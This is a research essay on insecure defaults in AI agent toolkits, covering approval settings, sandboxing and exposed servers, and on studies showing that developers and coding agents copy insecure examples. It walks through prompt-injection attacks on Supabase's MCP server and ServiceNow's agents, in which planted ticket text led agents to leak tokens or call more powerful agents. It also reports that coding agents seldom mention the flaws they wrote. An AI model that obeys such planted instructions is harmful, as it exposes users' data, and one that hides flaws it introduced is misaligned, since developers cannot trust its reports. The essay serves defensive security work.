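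The Agents SDK, OpenAI's library for building agents, behaves differently in its two language versions. For the JavaScript version, OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* documents that `requireApproval` "Defaults to 'never'", the opposite of the API's default. The simplest example omits the setting, so if a developer copies it, tools run without approval and nothing in the code shows this.

That example connects to a server that answers questions about a public code repository. A few paragraphs later, the same page has an approval example for the same server. In it, two tools that search the repository run without approval, but `fetch_generic_url_content`, which fetches content from a web address, always needs approval. An attacker could use such a tool to steal data by getting the model to put the data in the address. OpenAI evidently considered the tool worth checking, yet the simplest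 example lets the model call it without approval.

In Python, the developer passes settings in the same form that the API receives. The basic example in OpenAI's *Model context protocol (MCP)* explicitly sets approvals to "never", presumably because the API would otherwise request approval. Removing that line from the Python example should therefore turn approvals on, while the JavaScript example has no such line and never requests approval. OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* shows the two versions side by side without mentioning the difference.

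The Python documentation also has a good example, which sets approval to "always" and supplies a function that approves one harmless tool and refuses everything else, with a note to escalate to a human reviewer. Microsoft was more careful from the start in one sample for Foundry, its platform for building agents. The sample connects an agent to GitHub's MCP server, which can change repositories as well as read them, and sets `require_approval="always"`.

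Developers can also reduce the need for approvals by offering the model fewer tools. OpenAI's *Guide to Using the Responses API's MCP Tool* recommends listing the tools an agent may use and suggests leaving out those that can write data or have financial consequences. Its sample restricts the agent to two search tools and sets approval to "never", which is much safer without the riskier tools.

### Claude's permission modes

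Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK by default denies any call that needs approval unless a rule, a person or the developer's own code approves it, according to Anthropic's documentation from 24 November 2026. Calls that only read files in the working directory don't need approval.

Anthropic's *Quickstart* relaxes permissions so that the agent can fix bugs without interruption. It puts three tools, `Read`, `Edit` and `Glob`, on the `allowed_tools` list and sets `permission_mode` to `"acceptEdits"`.

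These two settings permit more than they appear to. `allowed_tools` lists the tools the agent can use without asking, but other tools remain available. `acceptEdits` approves file edits and, according to the documentation, shell commands that move, copy and delete files within the working directory. By those rules, the quickstart's agent can delete project files without approval, even though neither deletion nor the shell appears in the example.

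The limits still protect the rest of the machine. Most other shell commands would need approval, and the quickstart has no way to give it, so the SDK refuses them. A later snippet on the same page increases the risk by adding `Bash`, the shell tool, to the pre-approved list. The agent can then run nearly any command, and a hostile instruction in a file it reads may be enough to trigger one.

Anthropic's most permissive mode, `bypassPermissions`, is much harder to enter by accident. The documentation warns developers to use it "with extreme caution". On Linux and macOS, the software will not start in this mode with administrator rights unless it detects a sandbox. For agents that run unattended, Anthropic recommends combining a short list of approved tools with the `dontAsk` mode, which automatically denies any request for approval.

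Google's Agent Development Kit had the looser default of the two in late 2025. It ran a developer's function without confirmation unless the developer set `require_confirmation=True`. Google's quickstart left the setting out, but the example was safe because its agent could only look up the weather and the time. It would have stopped being safe if a developer had swapped in a function that issued refunds.

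### Where smolagents runs generated code

Some agents act by writing code instead of requesting one tool at a time. In smolagents, a library from the AI company Hugging Face, `CodeAgent` writes Python that calls its tools. Where that code runs matters more than any approval setting, because a few lines of Python can do many things at once.

An early version of Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* explains that the code runs by default "in your environment", meaning on the developer's own machine. The code runs in Hugging Face's own restricted interpreter rather than ordinary Python. The interpreter imports only the libraries the developer lists and stops after a maximum number of operations. Hugging Face acknowledges that this "is not watertight". For example, code with permission to use an image library could fill the disk with pictures.

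Hugging Face later gave firmer advice. A 2025 version of its *smolagents documentation* says that the only secure way to run the code is to isolate it from the local environment. This takes one argument, `executor_type="e2b"`, and an account with E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes. Developers can instead use Docker, which runs on their own machine.

The quick demo in Hugging Face's *smolagents 1.25.0*, released in 2026, doesn't follow this advice. It creates a `CodeAgent` with a web search tool and doesn't choose a sandbox, so the agent's code presumably runs locally. The agent reads text written by strangers in its search results, then writes code with that text in its context. Only the restricted interpreter protects the developer's machine from a hostile web page.

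One practical reason for this choice is that a demo that needs an account with a second company, or a working Docker installation, will fail for many people on the first try. Hugging Face also reports that it used the restricted interpreter in many projects without seeing any damage, although that is weak evidence of how it would hold up against someone trying to break out. LangChain and AutoGen, two other toolkits, have changed how they run generated code.

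Other smolagents defaults are safe. Version 1.26.0 doesn't give agents the library's standard tools unless the developer enables them, though an example in the Hugging Face guided tour does so with `add_base_tools=True`. By default, the same version avoids pickle, a Python data format that can run code when a program opens it. Hugging Face's *Python code executors* labels the safer format "default, recommended" and attaches a security warning to the alternative.

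### Supabase's database connector

Supabase hosts databases for app developers, and in 2025 it released an MCP server that let coding agents such as Cursor work with those databases. In the original setup, the developer pasted a personal access token into a configuration file. The agent could then read and write data in every project the token covered.

The security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack on this arrangement in mid-2025. Its test application stored customers' support tickets in a Supabase database, along with a private table of access tokens. The attacker submitted a ticket containing instructions for a coding agent. When a developer asked Cursor to show the latest tickets, the agent read the instructions, looked up the private table and copied its contents into the ticket as a reply, which the attacker could see by refreshing the page.

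Authentication worked as intended in this case. The attacker used an ordinary customer account, and the developer was entitled to see the whole database. Supabase's row-level security restricts each user to particular rows, but the agent connected with a privileged role that bypassed it.

Supabase then began recommending two options in its setup instructions: `--read-only`, which makes the server run queries as a database user that can't change anything, and `--project-ref`, which limits the server to one project. `--read-only` would have stopped this attack at its last step, because the agent could not have written the stolen tokens into the ticket. An agent with another way to send data out, such as email or web access, could still have leaked them.

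Developers had to add both options themselves, so Supabase had narrowed its official example but left the software's default broad. Someone who copied the new instructions got the safer setup, but an older configuration file kept its write access. Supabase also began wrapping query results in a warning not to follow instructions inside them. This probably blocks some attacks, but it relies on the model to keep data and instructions apart, which David C argues models can't reliably do.

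### ServiceNow's agents and their default teams

Companies use ServiceNow to handle IT tickets, HR requests and similar work. Its Now Assist feature lets staff build agents with little programming. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni showed how an attacker could make a harmless Now Assist agent act against its user by having it call on a more powerful agent.

The attack depended on ServiceNow's default settings, which put new agents on the same team and made them discoverable, so one agent could find another and pass it part of a task. The default language models also supported this. A company that built a simple agent to sort tickets and another to edit records had therefore connected them, perhaps without anyone deciding to.

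In AppOmni's test, a user with few permissions hid instructions in a ticket's text field. A more senior employee later asked the simple agent to process the ticket. The agent didn't have the tools to carry out the hidden instructions, so it passed them to an agent that did. This second agent read or changed records that the attacker wasn't allowed to access. The attack worked even with ServiceNow's prompt injection protection switched on.

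Now Assist agents normally act with the rights of whoever starts the conversation. This is a sensible rule, meant to keep junior employees from using an agent to exceed their own rights, but here it helped the attacker, who only had to wait for someone with greater rights to open the ticket. If an administrator opened it, the agents acted with that administrator's rights.

AppOmni recommended that companies separate agents into teams by task and require human approval for the powerful ones. ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation to explain the settings. AWS did the same two months later for AgentCore's roles.

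## Experiments: do developers and coding agents copy what the examples show?

Better documentation protects a deployment only if developers read it and act on it. We can't learn from the case reports whether they do, or whether someone who deployed an open server would have opened it regardless of the documentation. Experiments are better suited to both questions because researchers decide who sees which material and then compare the results.

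The main experiments on human developers date from 2016 to 2018, before agent toolkits existed, and concern phone apps and encryption. The evidence on coding agents is much newer.

### Four sources of help for Android developers

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2016), in *You Get Where You're Looking for*, studied how the information developers consult affects the security of their code. The 54 participants, most of them students, came from the Washington, DC, area and two German university towns. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) described the experiment again in a magazine article.

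The researchers split the participants into four groups of 13 or 14. One group could use only the official Android documentation, and another only Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. A third had two books, and the fourth could use those books and anything on the web.

Participants had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four programming tasks. The instructions didn't mention security, but each task had at least one secure and one insecure solution. In one task, they had to make part of an app available to other apps from the same developer. An easy way was to set a flag that opened it to every app on the phone, and some Android mechanisms were already open this way by default. The mistake resembles publishing an agent's port on every network interface so that one colleague can connect.

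| Permitted source | Working solutions | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| Books | 37 | 27 | 10 |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 10 |
| Stack Overflow only | 35 | 18 | 17 |

With the official documentation, 86% of working solutions were secure, against 51% with Stack Overflow. But each group produced 18 secure working solutions. The official documentation group solved only 40% of its tasks, so it seems to have produced less insecure code partly because many of its attempts didn't work.

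The free-choice group behaved most like developers at work. All started with a Google search and read some official documentation, and all but one also visited Stack Overflow. As time ran out, they often pasted Stack Overflow snippets. Their results were closer to the Stack Overflow group's than to the official-documentation group's.

Few participants seem to have thought about security. They thought aloud as they worked, and in 79% of tasks they never mentioned it. Some noticed the problem and went ahead anyway, including one who said "I know this is a very bad idea" and used the snippet. The 14 participants with recent professional programming experience finished slightly more tasks than the others, but their code was no more secure.

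In this experiment, the official material was secure but hard to use, and the easy material was unofficial. With many agent toolkits, the official quickstart is the easy material. If developers use whatever works first, an insecure quickstart could do more harm than an insecure forum post because it also has the maintainer's authority. The experiment didn't test this, since it had no group with an insecure official example.

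### Defaults and examples in Python encryption libraries

Acar, Backes and colleagues also ran a larger experiment on defaults and documentation for *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*. They recruited 256 Python developers through GitHub and gave each of them one of five encryption libraries. The tasks included creating a key, storing it safely and encrypting some text. The instructions gave participants a reason to think about security by describing an app for people who collect evidence in dangerous places and whose devices might be seized.

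PyCrypto, the most popular of the five libraries, left most choices to the developer. Its default encryption mode, ECB, turns identical blocks of text into identical encrypted blocks, so patterns in the original remain visible, and the documentation didn't warn about this. Three other libraries, cryptography.io, Keyczar and PyNaCl, made many of these choices for the developer.

PyCrypto users who encrypted text with a shared key made 23 errors in the choice of mode and 17 in the choice of algorithm. Users of the three simpler libraries made none of either kind, because developers can't keep an insecure setting that the library doesn't offer. This is the best experimental evidence for secure defaults among these studies.

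Acar and colleagues also estimated the odds that a working solution was secure, meaning the number of secure solutions for each insecure one. Compared with PyCrypto, the odds were about 25 times as high with Keyczar, 19 times with cryptography.io and 11 times with PyNaCl. These estimates are rough. Keyczar's could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 95, because its users produced only 23 working solutions. Many Keyczar users complained about its documentation, and their odds of getting a program to work at all were a tenth of those with PyCrypto. The researchers worry that developers who give up on such a library will go back to a less secure one. A toolkit with a safe but frustrating quickstart would have the same problem.

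The evidence on examples is more mixed. PyCrypto and M2Crypto, the fifth library, both let developers choose the encryption algorithm. In the key-storage task, 11 PyCrypto users chose DES, an outdated algorithm, while no M2Crypto user chose an insecure one. When the researchers searched Google for each library's name and "encryption", the first results for PyCrypto had code that used DES, and those for M2Crypto had code that used AES, a secure algorithm. Nine of the 11 DES users named the posts they had consulted, and those posts contained insecure code. The researchers assigned the libraries largely at random, so chance also determined which examples a participant would find. But the two libraries differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples.

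Two results suggest that developers don't simply copy the examples they see. The documentation for cryptography.io had an example with a random salt (data mixed into a password before the program derives a key from it), but the library's users chose fixed salts more often than anyone else, perhaps because the documentation didn't explain why the salt should be random. Pasting code also raised the odds of a working solution about threefold but didn't help to predict whether the solution was secure, presumably because security depended more on which code people pasted than on whether they pasted any.

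In 78 of 396 tasks, about a fifth, participants believed their code was secure when it wasn't. Experience with Python made no noticeable difference to how secure their code was.

Of the 1,571 people who agreed to take part, only 256 finished with usable results, and the dropout rate was higher for Keyczar and M2Crypto. The experiment therefore compares only developers persistent enough to finish. It also compares whole libraries, so it can't separate the effect of defaults from the effect of documentation.

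### What happened when PyCrypto warned its users

Someone might choose an insecure setting because they don't know about the risk or because they accept it. *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that helps separate these explanations. The researchers modified PyCrypto so that certain insecure choices produced a warning in the developer's terminal. The warning named the risk, pointed to the line of code, offered a secure replacement and explained how to turn the warning off. Some of the 53 participants used this version and the rest used ordinary PyCrypto.

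The modified library gave 11 warnings, and after eight of them the participant made the code secure. In 22 comparable cases without a warning, only one participant did. Most participants had evidently made the insecure choice out of ignorance or habit, not preference. In five of the eight repaired cases, the participant chose a different secure mode from the one in the suggested code, so they weren't simply copying the new advice either.

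These numbers are small, and the warnings appeared in only half of the insecure cases in the warning group because the modified library didn't detect every kind of mistake.

Nobody in the experiment gained anything from using DES, and switching to AES took them a few minutes at most. Insecure agent settings, however, can be useful to the deployer. Someone who has an agent listen on 0.0.0.0 may want colleagues to reach it, and someone who turns off approvals may want it to run overnight. Some deployers would probably keep these settings even after reading a warning.

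### Tracing copied code in published software

In a laboratory, researchers can watch people copy. In published software, they have only the finished code and must infer where it came from.

Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues made this inference on a very large scale in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017). They collected code snippets from Stack Overflow and used a machine-learning classifier to sort them into secure and insecure. They then searched 1.3 million Android apps for the same code using static analysis, which examines a program without running it. They found security-related snippets in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps, or roughly 196,000, had at least one insecure snippet.

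Copying from Stack Overflow is the obvious explanation for a match, but the app's developer and the person who posted the answer may both have used the same manual or older project. Apps also often include libraries written by other people, so one programmer's copying could show up in many apps. The 97.9% is a share of apps, so it doesn't mean that nearly all the copied snippets were insecure.

Unruh, Shastry and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery*, studied online tutorials, a source closer to a quickstart. They reviewed the first five results of six Google searches, such as "mysql tutorial", and found vulnerable code in nine of the 30 tutorials. They then looked for similar code in 64,415 GitHub projects written in PHP, a language for websites.

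Their method can be illustrated with two invented lines:

```php
$name = $_POST['name'];
$rows = mysql_query("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '$name'");
```

The first line takes text from a web form, and the second puts it straight into a database query. A visitor who types database commands into the form can change what the query does, an attack known as SQL injection. To find copies, the researchers' program replaced the names and quoted text with wildcards but kept the structure, so a copy still matched after its author had renamed everything. The resulting pattern was code that takes a value from a list, stores it in a variable, and uses that variable in a function call.

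The program found 820 matches, and a manual review identified 117 of them as vulnerabilities. Only eight replicated tutorial code, all from one popular SQL tutorial on the first page of Google's results. Unruh and colleagues describe the link between tutorials and vulnerabilities as "substantial, if not causal", which seems too strong for the other 109. Thousands of PHP programmers could have written two similar lines without seeing the tutorial. One pattern for SQL injection matched a different flaw, which let an attacker choose which file the application opened, and that code is very unlikely to have come from a tutorial about databases.

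The method could also miss real copies, because the program found no match if a developer had inserted a line of their own between two copied ones. Eight confirmed copies is therefore a minimum for the tutorials studied. The study started from only nine tutorials, so its count is weak evidence about tutorials in general. All eight copies were in projects with three or fewer "stars", GitHub's measure of popularity, so the projects may have had few users who could be harmed.

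The same problem is worse in searches of public repositories for copied toolkit settings, because many people would type a single value like `0.0.0.0` without help. A distinctive placeholder password, an odd service name or a misspelt comment from the official file would be much better evidence of copying.

### Coding agents and the code around them

Coding agents are now often the ones reading the examples. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of over 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used such agents every day at work. An agent reads files in a project before it writes new ones, so any insecure code there can serve as an example. The study tested how strongly that code influences what the agent writes.

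In their first experiment, Sun and colleagues gave coding agents 96 tasks. Each task was to write a small web application alongside finished ones in the same folder. The new application didn't depend on the finished ones, and the instructions didn't mention them. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of every finished application. Each agent tried each task three times in each of three settings: with up to five insecure applications, with up to five secure ones, and with none. An attempt succeeded if the new application worked and withstood a series of attacks.

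The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with having no neighbours. The paper reports most of these figures directly, and the two marked "about" are calculated from its averages.

| Agent's model | With insecure neighbours | With secure neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | about +2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about −3.5 | +9.0 |

The harm from insecure neighbours is small, amounting to about six of 288 attempts for Claude Opus 5. But all three agents moved in the same direction, even though the task didn't require them to look at the neighbours. Neighbours whose flaws couldn't occur in the new application made little consistent difference.

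The second experiment produced much larger effects. The researchers took 20 known memory-safety flaws in five open-source projects, including the video software FFmpeg, and deleted the code around each flaw. They made similar code elsewhere in the project secure in one version and insecure in the other. An agent then had to write the missing part from a short description, and the researchers tested the result with an input known to trigger the original flaw.

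One task, from the smart card toolset OpenSC, required the agent to extend a file path by two bytes. A secure solution first checks that there is room for them. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote this check when a neighbouring file that did nearly the same job had one. When the researchers removed the check from that file, the agent read the file and left the check out of its own code.

Across all 20 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91% of the time with secure code nearby and 42% with insecure code nearby. This 49-point gap was the largest among the five agents, including newer ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The smallest gap was 25 points and the average was 35.4. The experiment had no neutral version, so the gap combines the harm from bad examples with the help from good ones. The test for success was also narrow, because the project only had to build and survive one known attack.

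Instructions changed the effect but did not remove it. Agents told to follow the project's existing style copied more of both its secure and insecure code, and the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol grew to 55 points. When reminded to follow good security practice, the same agent succeeded every time with secure code nearby, but only 68% of the time with insecure code nearby. Warning agents not to bring in bugs from existing code also helped, but in the web tasks it reduced the benefit of nearby secure code. The agents seem to have relied less on existing code in general, rather than distinguishing secure code from insecure code.

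After some of the runs that reproduced the flaw, the researchers asked three of the agents to review their work. The agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, they cited similar vulnerable code in 76.5% of cases. An agent's explanation of its own output is weak evidence of the cause, but here it is consistent with the controlled comparison. Agents rarely mentioned the flaw unless asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about it in 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three agents never did. A developer who asks for a working server and reads only the agent's closing message would usually not learn about the flaw.

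Sun and colleagues also review earlier tests. In one, Pearce and colleagues found that including a secure or vulnerable function in the prompt changed the security of code from GitHub Copilot, which completes code as the developer types. The benchmarks in the review ask a model to write an application or fix an issue in a project. Installing a toolkit from its official documentation is a different task, because the main question is which settings the agent leaves in place.

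### How far the results carry over to agent toolkits

A quickstart should be easier to copy than anything in these experiments. Developers have to adapt an encryption snippet to fit their program, and may improve or worsen it in the process, but they can run a Docker Compose file unchanged. The Android and Python participants were also writing code themselves, while a developer who starts a toolkit may never open its configuration file.

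On the other hand, some of a toolkit's insecure settings are easier to notice than a weak encryption mode. Anyone who opens a visual builder and lands in the editor without entering a password can see that it has no login. The developer can't see as easily who else can reach it, or what the agent's cloud role permits. I therefore expect the encryption results to apply best to permissions and listening addresses, and less well to a missing login page.

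Participants in the human experiments weren't protecting real systems, which could bias the results either way. A participant with twenty minutes and no customers has little reason to be careful, and no colleague will review the code before release. But the Python participants had just read that powerful people might seize their users' devices, a reminder that a developer trying out a toolkit doesn't get.

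The timing also differs, because these experiments examined newly written code. A quickstart is often meant for a trial on a laptop, and the danger comes later, when the developer moves the result to a public server. Some developers will check the settings at that point, but the experiments didn't measure how many, so we can't use them to work out the share of deployments that stay insecure.

For coding agents, the main gap in the evidence is between copying neighbouring code and following official instructions. Code in the same project shows an agent how the team does things, and matching it is often what the developer wants. A quickstart has a different kind of authority and may come with a warning that it is for development only. An agent might take that warning more seriously than a hurried human would, but it might also treat the official file as the correct answer.

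The agent experiments give a hint about which is more likely. The effect was small when agents could ignore the existing code and large when they needed it for the task. An agent that deploys an unfamiliar toolkit needs the quickstart, so the larger effect may be the better guide. But `AUTH_ENABLED: "false"` is much easier to spot than a missing check on the length of a file path, which might reduce the effect considerably.

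Agents may also repeat a quickstart they haven't been given. In 64% of its runs on the open-source projects, GLM 5.3's reasoning mentioned remembering the original code, although the researchers couldn't check whether it remembered correctly. A model might similarly reproduce settings from a toolkit's old documentation after the maintainers have corrected them.

Taken together, the studies make it likely that an insecure quickstart causes some insecure deployments. They don't support any particular estimate of how many.

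### A randomised test of two quickstarts

A direct test would randomly assign each participant one of two quickstarts for the same toolkit. The unsafe version would publish the port on every network interface, with the login off and the shell tool on. The safe version would use the loopback address, generate a password and leave the shell tool off. Both should be about equally long and produce a working agent equally fast, so that differences in participants' patience don't skew the results.

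Participants should set up the agent on a rented server so that a colleague in another city can use it. If they only had to get it running, the people with the safe version would have no reason to change the address, and the result would be predictable. To give the colleague access, they have to open the server, and the researchers can see whether they keep the login when they do.

At the end, the researchers would try to use each agent from outside and count the exploitable misconfigurations. The effect of the quickstart is the difference between the two groups:

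effect = share exposed with the unsafe version − share exposed with the safe version

If 60% of the first group and 10% of the second left a server open, the unsafe quickstart would have added 50 percentage points. If the figures were 60% and 55%, most of these people would have opened the server anyway, so it would be a mistake to blame the quickstart. The researchers should count everyone who started, because dropout varied between libraries in the Python experiment and could vary here too. If they counted only the people who finished, a safe quickstart that made half its readers give up would look better than it was.

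The number of participants an experiment needs depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 30% at the usual level of statistical significance, it would need about 93 people in each group. For a fall from 50% to 40%, it would need nearly 390. The human experiments described here had far smaller groups than that, so they could easily miss a small effect.

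Two more groups would separate the effect of the software's default from that of the official example. The default could be safe or unsafe, and the example could either override it or leave it alone. PraisonAI had a safe default listening address, but its example used an unsafe one. AgentCore generated an unsafe role by default when the developer didn't specify one. A maintainer would want to know whether the default or the example is more urgent to fix.

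Real servers with real keys would put participants at risk, so a laboratory version needs dummy keys and an isolated network, which make it less realistic. A maintainer could get closer to ordinary use by introducing a safer quickstart gradually, showing it to a random half of the documentation's visitors a few weeks before the rest. Nobody would get a worse page than before. Linking a page view to a server that appears later would be difficult, however, because it would require the deployer's consent. *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security* (Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags, 2021) studied a related question, whether the ranking of secure and insecure examples in Google's results affects software security, and treated re-ranking as a possible remedy.

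The same test on coding agents would be much cheaper, since researchers can repeat it hundreds of times in sealed containers. They would have to rename the toolkit, so that a model couldn't rely on what it remembers, and cut off the internet. In half of its runs on the open-source projects, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to fetch the original code and failed only because the container had no network access. Another version of the quickstart should keep the unsafe settings but add a sentence saying they are for development only. AWS and Langflow's maintainers both relied on such sentences, and this version would measure how often an agent acts on one.

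## Measurements: how deployed systems are configured

Experiments can test whether an insecure quickstart changes what people do, but they don't measure how many real servers are open. To measure that, some researchers scan the internet for servers that respond to requests from anyone, and others collect the configuration files that developers publish on GitHub. Neither method records why a setting has its value.

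### How an internet-wide scan works

FOFA, Shodan and Censys are search engines for internet-connected machines. They try to connect to public internet addresses on many ports (numbered channels, such as the 8080 in the invented quickstart) and store whatever comes back, such as a page title or a security certificate. Researchers search these records for signs of a particular program. For instance, a server that answers "Ollama is running" on port 11434 is probably running Ollama. To find out whether it requires a login, someone has to send it a request without credentials and check whether the server fulfills it.

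Some of the servers a scan finds are decoys that security researchers set up to watch attackers. Hammouchi and Lenzini built one that imitates nine self-hosted programs, including Ollama, Jupyter and OpenClaw, from a single machine. It replies with prewritten text instead of running a model. A scan could record it as nine exposed AI services, and the fake Ollama would count as a server without a login. Asking it to solve a problem would reveal that it is fake, but sending the same question to a genuine server uses a stranger's computing time.

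Other servers are public on purpose. People use Gradio, a Python toolkit, to share web demos of their models, so a Gradio page without a login may be what its owner wanted. A scan can also count one machine many times, or misidentify a program because its page title is similar to another program's.

### 320,102 services in April 2025

*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that on 20 April 2025, FOFA listed 320,102 public services that appeared to run one of 15 AI programs. For most of the programs, the researchers also sent requests without credentials to a sample of the services, meant to give a margin of error of five percentage points. The table shows seven of the programs.

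| Program | Use | Services found | Sampled services that answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Running models | 155,423 | 309 of 384 |
| Open WebUI | Chat interface | 37,242 | 2 of 381 |
| Jan | Chat interface | 28,445 | 5 of 380 |
| Jupyter Notebook | Interactive programming | 24,531 | 53 of 379 |
| ComfyUI | Building image and model workflows | 15,219 | 42 of 375 |
| Gradio | Web demos | 9,729 | 60 of 370 |
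| vLLM | Running models | 6,077 | 10 of 362 |

Most of the 320,102 exposed systems are model servers, chat interfaces or notebooks, not agents. Ollama alone accounts for almost half. An open model server can still affect an agent that depends on it, because a stranger may be able to use up the server's computing time or delete its models.

About 80% of the sampled Ollama servers answered at least one request. If the sample was representative, between about 119,000 and 131,000 of the 155,423 servers would have done so. In the sample, 289 servers listed their models, 220 responded to a chat request and 109 responded at the address for deleting a model. Hou and colleagues say they sent only harmless, read-only requests, so those 109 servers presumably replied without necessarily allowing a stranger to delete anything. Only nine servers gave their version number. That looks more like a measurement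 problem than a security decision, since an operator who hid the version would be unlikely to leave the deletion address reachable.

The margin of error accounts for chance but not for misidentified services. The search for Jan looked for "Jan" in page titles on port 3000, which could presumably also match a page about events in January. Only five of the 380 sampled services answered, so either Jan's users had protected their servers or many of the pages weren't Jan.

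Duplicates are also a problem. FOFA listed 6,206 services under the domain nellasushi.es, all on two IP addresses. Hou and colleagues suspect that a hosting system copied one template many times. Decoys, or a web server that gives the same response to every request, would produce similar listings.

Although people often install Ollama and Open WebUI together, with Open WebUI as the chat page in front of Ollama, 80% of the Ollama sample responded to requests from strangers, compared with 0.5% of the Open WebUI sample. One explanation the researchers offer is that Open WebUI has stricter access controls. If this is right, similar deployers ended up with very different protection because of what each program required of them. However, the researchers sent different requests to each program, so the gap may be smaller than it appears.

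### Is Ollama public by default?

Hou and colleagues write that Ollama exposes its API publicly by default, without authentication. This conflicts with Hammouchi and Lenzini, who write that Ollama listens only on the loopback address by default. The documented multi-user configuration overrides that default by setting `OLLAMA_HOST=0.0.0.0`.

The second account is more convincing because it gives the exact setting. It also fits Hou and colleagues' discussion of causes, which describes programs that rely on listening only to localhost and then become reachable through containers or shared machines. An Ollama server that nobody had reconfigured would therefore not appear in a scan. Most of the 155,423 were probably open because a deployer, a copied configuration or a container had changed the address.

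Both papers treat the missing login as normal, and it results partly from Ollama's defaults. If Ollama generated a password whenever it listened on a public address, opening it to a colleague would do much less harm.

A scan can occasionally show how a server became public. Some ComfyUI servers let strangers read a summary of their system, and 41.28% of those had started with the option `--listen 0.0.0.0`, which a person or script had supplied. The number of servers this percentage covers is unclear, because the main sample contained only 17 with a readable summary and no whole number out of 17 gives 41.28%.

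### Newer counts

Later counts of exposed Ollama servers range from about a thousand to about 300,000. Cisco's security researchers found 1,139 through Shodan in September 2025, five months after Hou and colleagues found 155,423 through FOFA. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack, 2026) repeated the Shodan search in April 2026 and found more than 25,000. It attributes only part of the increase to Shodan's improved ability to recognise Ollama.

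Censys' *Ollama Drama* reports 10,600 servers that the company identified with high confidence. More than a quarter were not on Ollama's usual port, 11434, so a search limited to that port would have missed them. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,000 hosts, found in a larger scan that the security company SentinelOne worked on with Censys. In May 2026 the security company Cyera estimated about 300,000, according to NewMaxx's *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (2026).

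These figures come from different search engines, and the researchers had different standards for what counts as an Ollama server, so a growth curve drawn from them would mostly reflect changes in method. The figures still make it likely that at least tens of thousands of servers were exposed.

SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* reports that about 48% of the hosts in the SentinelLABS scan supported tool calling. A model needs another program to carry out its tool calls, so this is not a count of exposed agents. The risk is much greater if the same machine also runs an agent with tools, but we can't tell from this figure how many do.

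A broader search in September 2026 found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) attributes these figures to the company Mysterium VPN. Some of the other 98% may still restrict access, because HTTP authentication is only one kind of password check and a server with an ordinary login page might not use it.

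### Microsoft's figure for remote MCP servers

MCP servers are more directly relevant to agents because they provide agents' tools. Microsoft reported in May 2026 that 15% of remote MCP servers were "severely insecure" and let callers access sensitive internal data and operations without logging in. The figure comes from Defender for Cloud, which companies use to monitor their cloud systems.

Microsoft doesn't disclose how many servers it examined, when, or how it chose them. If it examined 40, 15% would be six servers, and given sampling error alone, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 29%. With 4,000, the range would be 14% to 16%. Microsoft has many customers, so a small sample seems unlikely.

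Selection bias is the more serious problem. Companies that pay for security monitoring may configure their servers better than hobbyists do, in which case 15% would be too low for MCP servers in general. As described, the figure also excludes servers that lack a login but offer only harmless tools, such as a search of public documentation, so the share without any login could be higher.

Microsoft attributes the exposure to servers that carry out tool actions with their own permissions instead of the caller's. The figure shows that strangers can access sensitive tools in real companies, but it can't be traced to any particular default because Microsoft doesn't say which toolkits produced the servers or whether their developers had followed an official example.

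### OpenClaw's default address and login

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own machines and instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can run shell commands, manage files and control a browser. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot, and it was briefly called Moltbot before it became OpenClaw in late January 2026. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it then gained 60,000 GitHub stars in four days.

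Other programs reach the agent through a server called the gateway, which normally uses port 18789. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) notes that the gateway's default address on an ordinary computer was already loopback in January 2026. The documentation advised people who wanted remote access to use an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection to the machine, instead of opening the port. OpenClaw's current documentation, *Configuration — gateway*, still lists loopback as the default.

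OpenClaw's default for containers has changed. A gateway that listens on loopback inside a container can't receive connections from outside it, even from the machine's owner. Another copy of the documentation, probably an older version, describes this problem and tells users to set the address to `lan` (0.0.0.0) or let the container share the host's network. Anyone who used a container then had to override the default to get a working system.

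By May 2026, OpenClaw adjusted the gateway's listening address automatically. *npm openclaw 2026.5.10-beta.5* (2026) describes a change that let the software detect machines from the hosting company Fly as containers, so that they would get the matching address. Under the current rule, the gateway listens on 0.0.0.0 if it detects a container and no one has chosen an address. OpenClaw's container image doesn't open a port on the host, so outsiders usually can't connect until the deployer publishes one.

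An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Gateway CLI* says that the software blocks any address beyond loopback unless authentication is on, and a tutorial by the Chinese community Datawhale says the same. According to the current documentation, OpenClaw requires a login by default even on loopback, and the set-up wizard generates a token. A deployer can turn the login off only by writing `mode: "none"`, which the wizard doesn't offer. For both address and login, OpenClaw on an ordinary computer is now secure by default.

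According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the gateway also won't start if its token or password is a placeholder from the published documentation. Someone who pastes the example without editing it therefore gets an error instead of a server with a publicly known credential.

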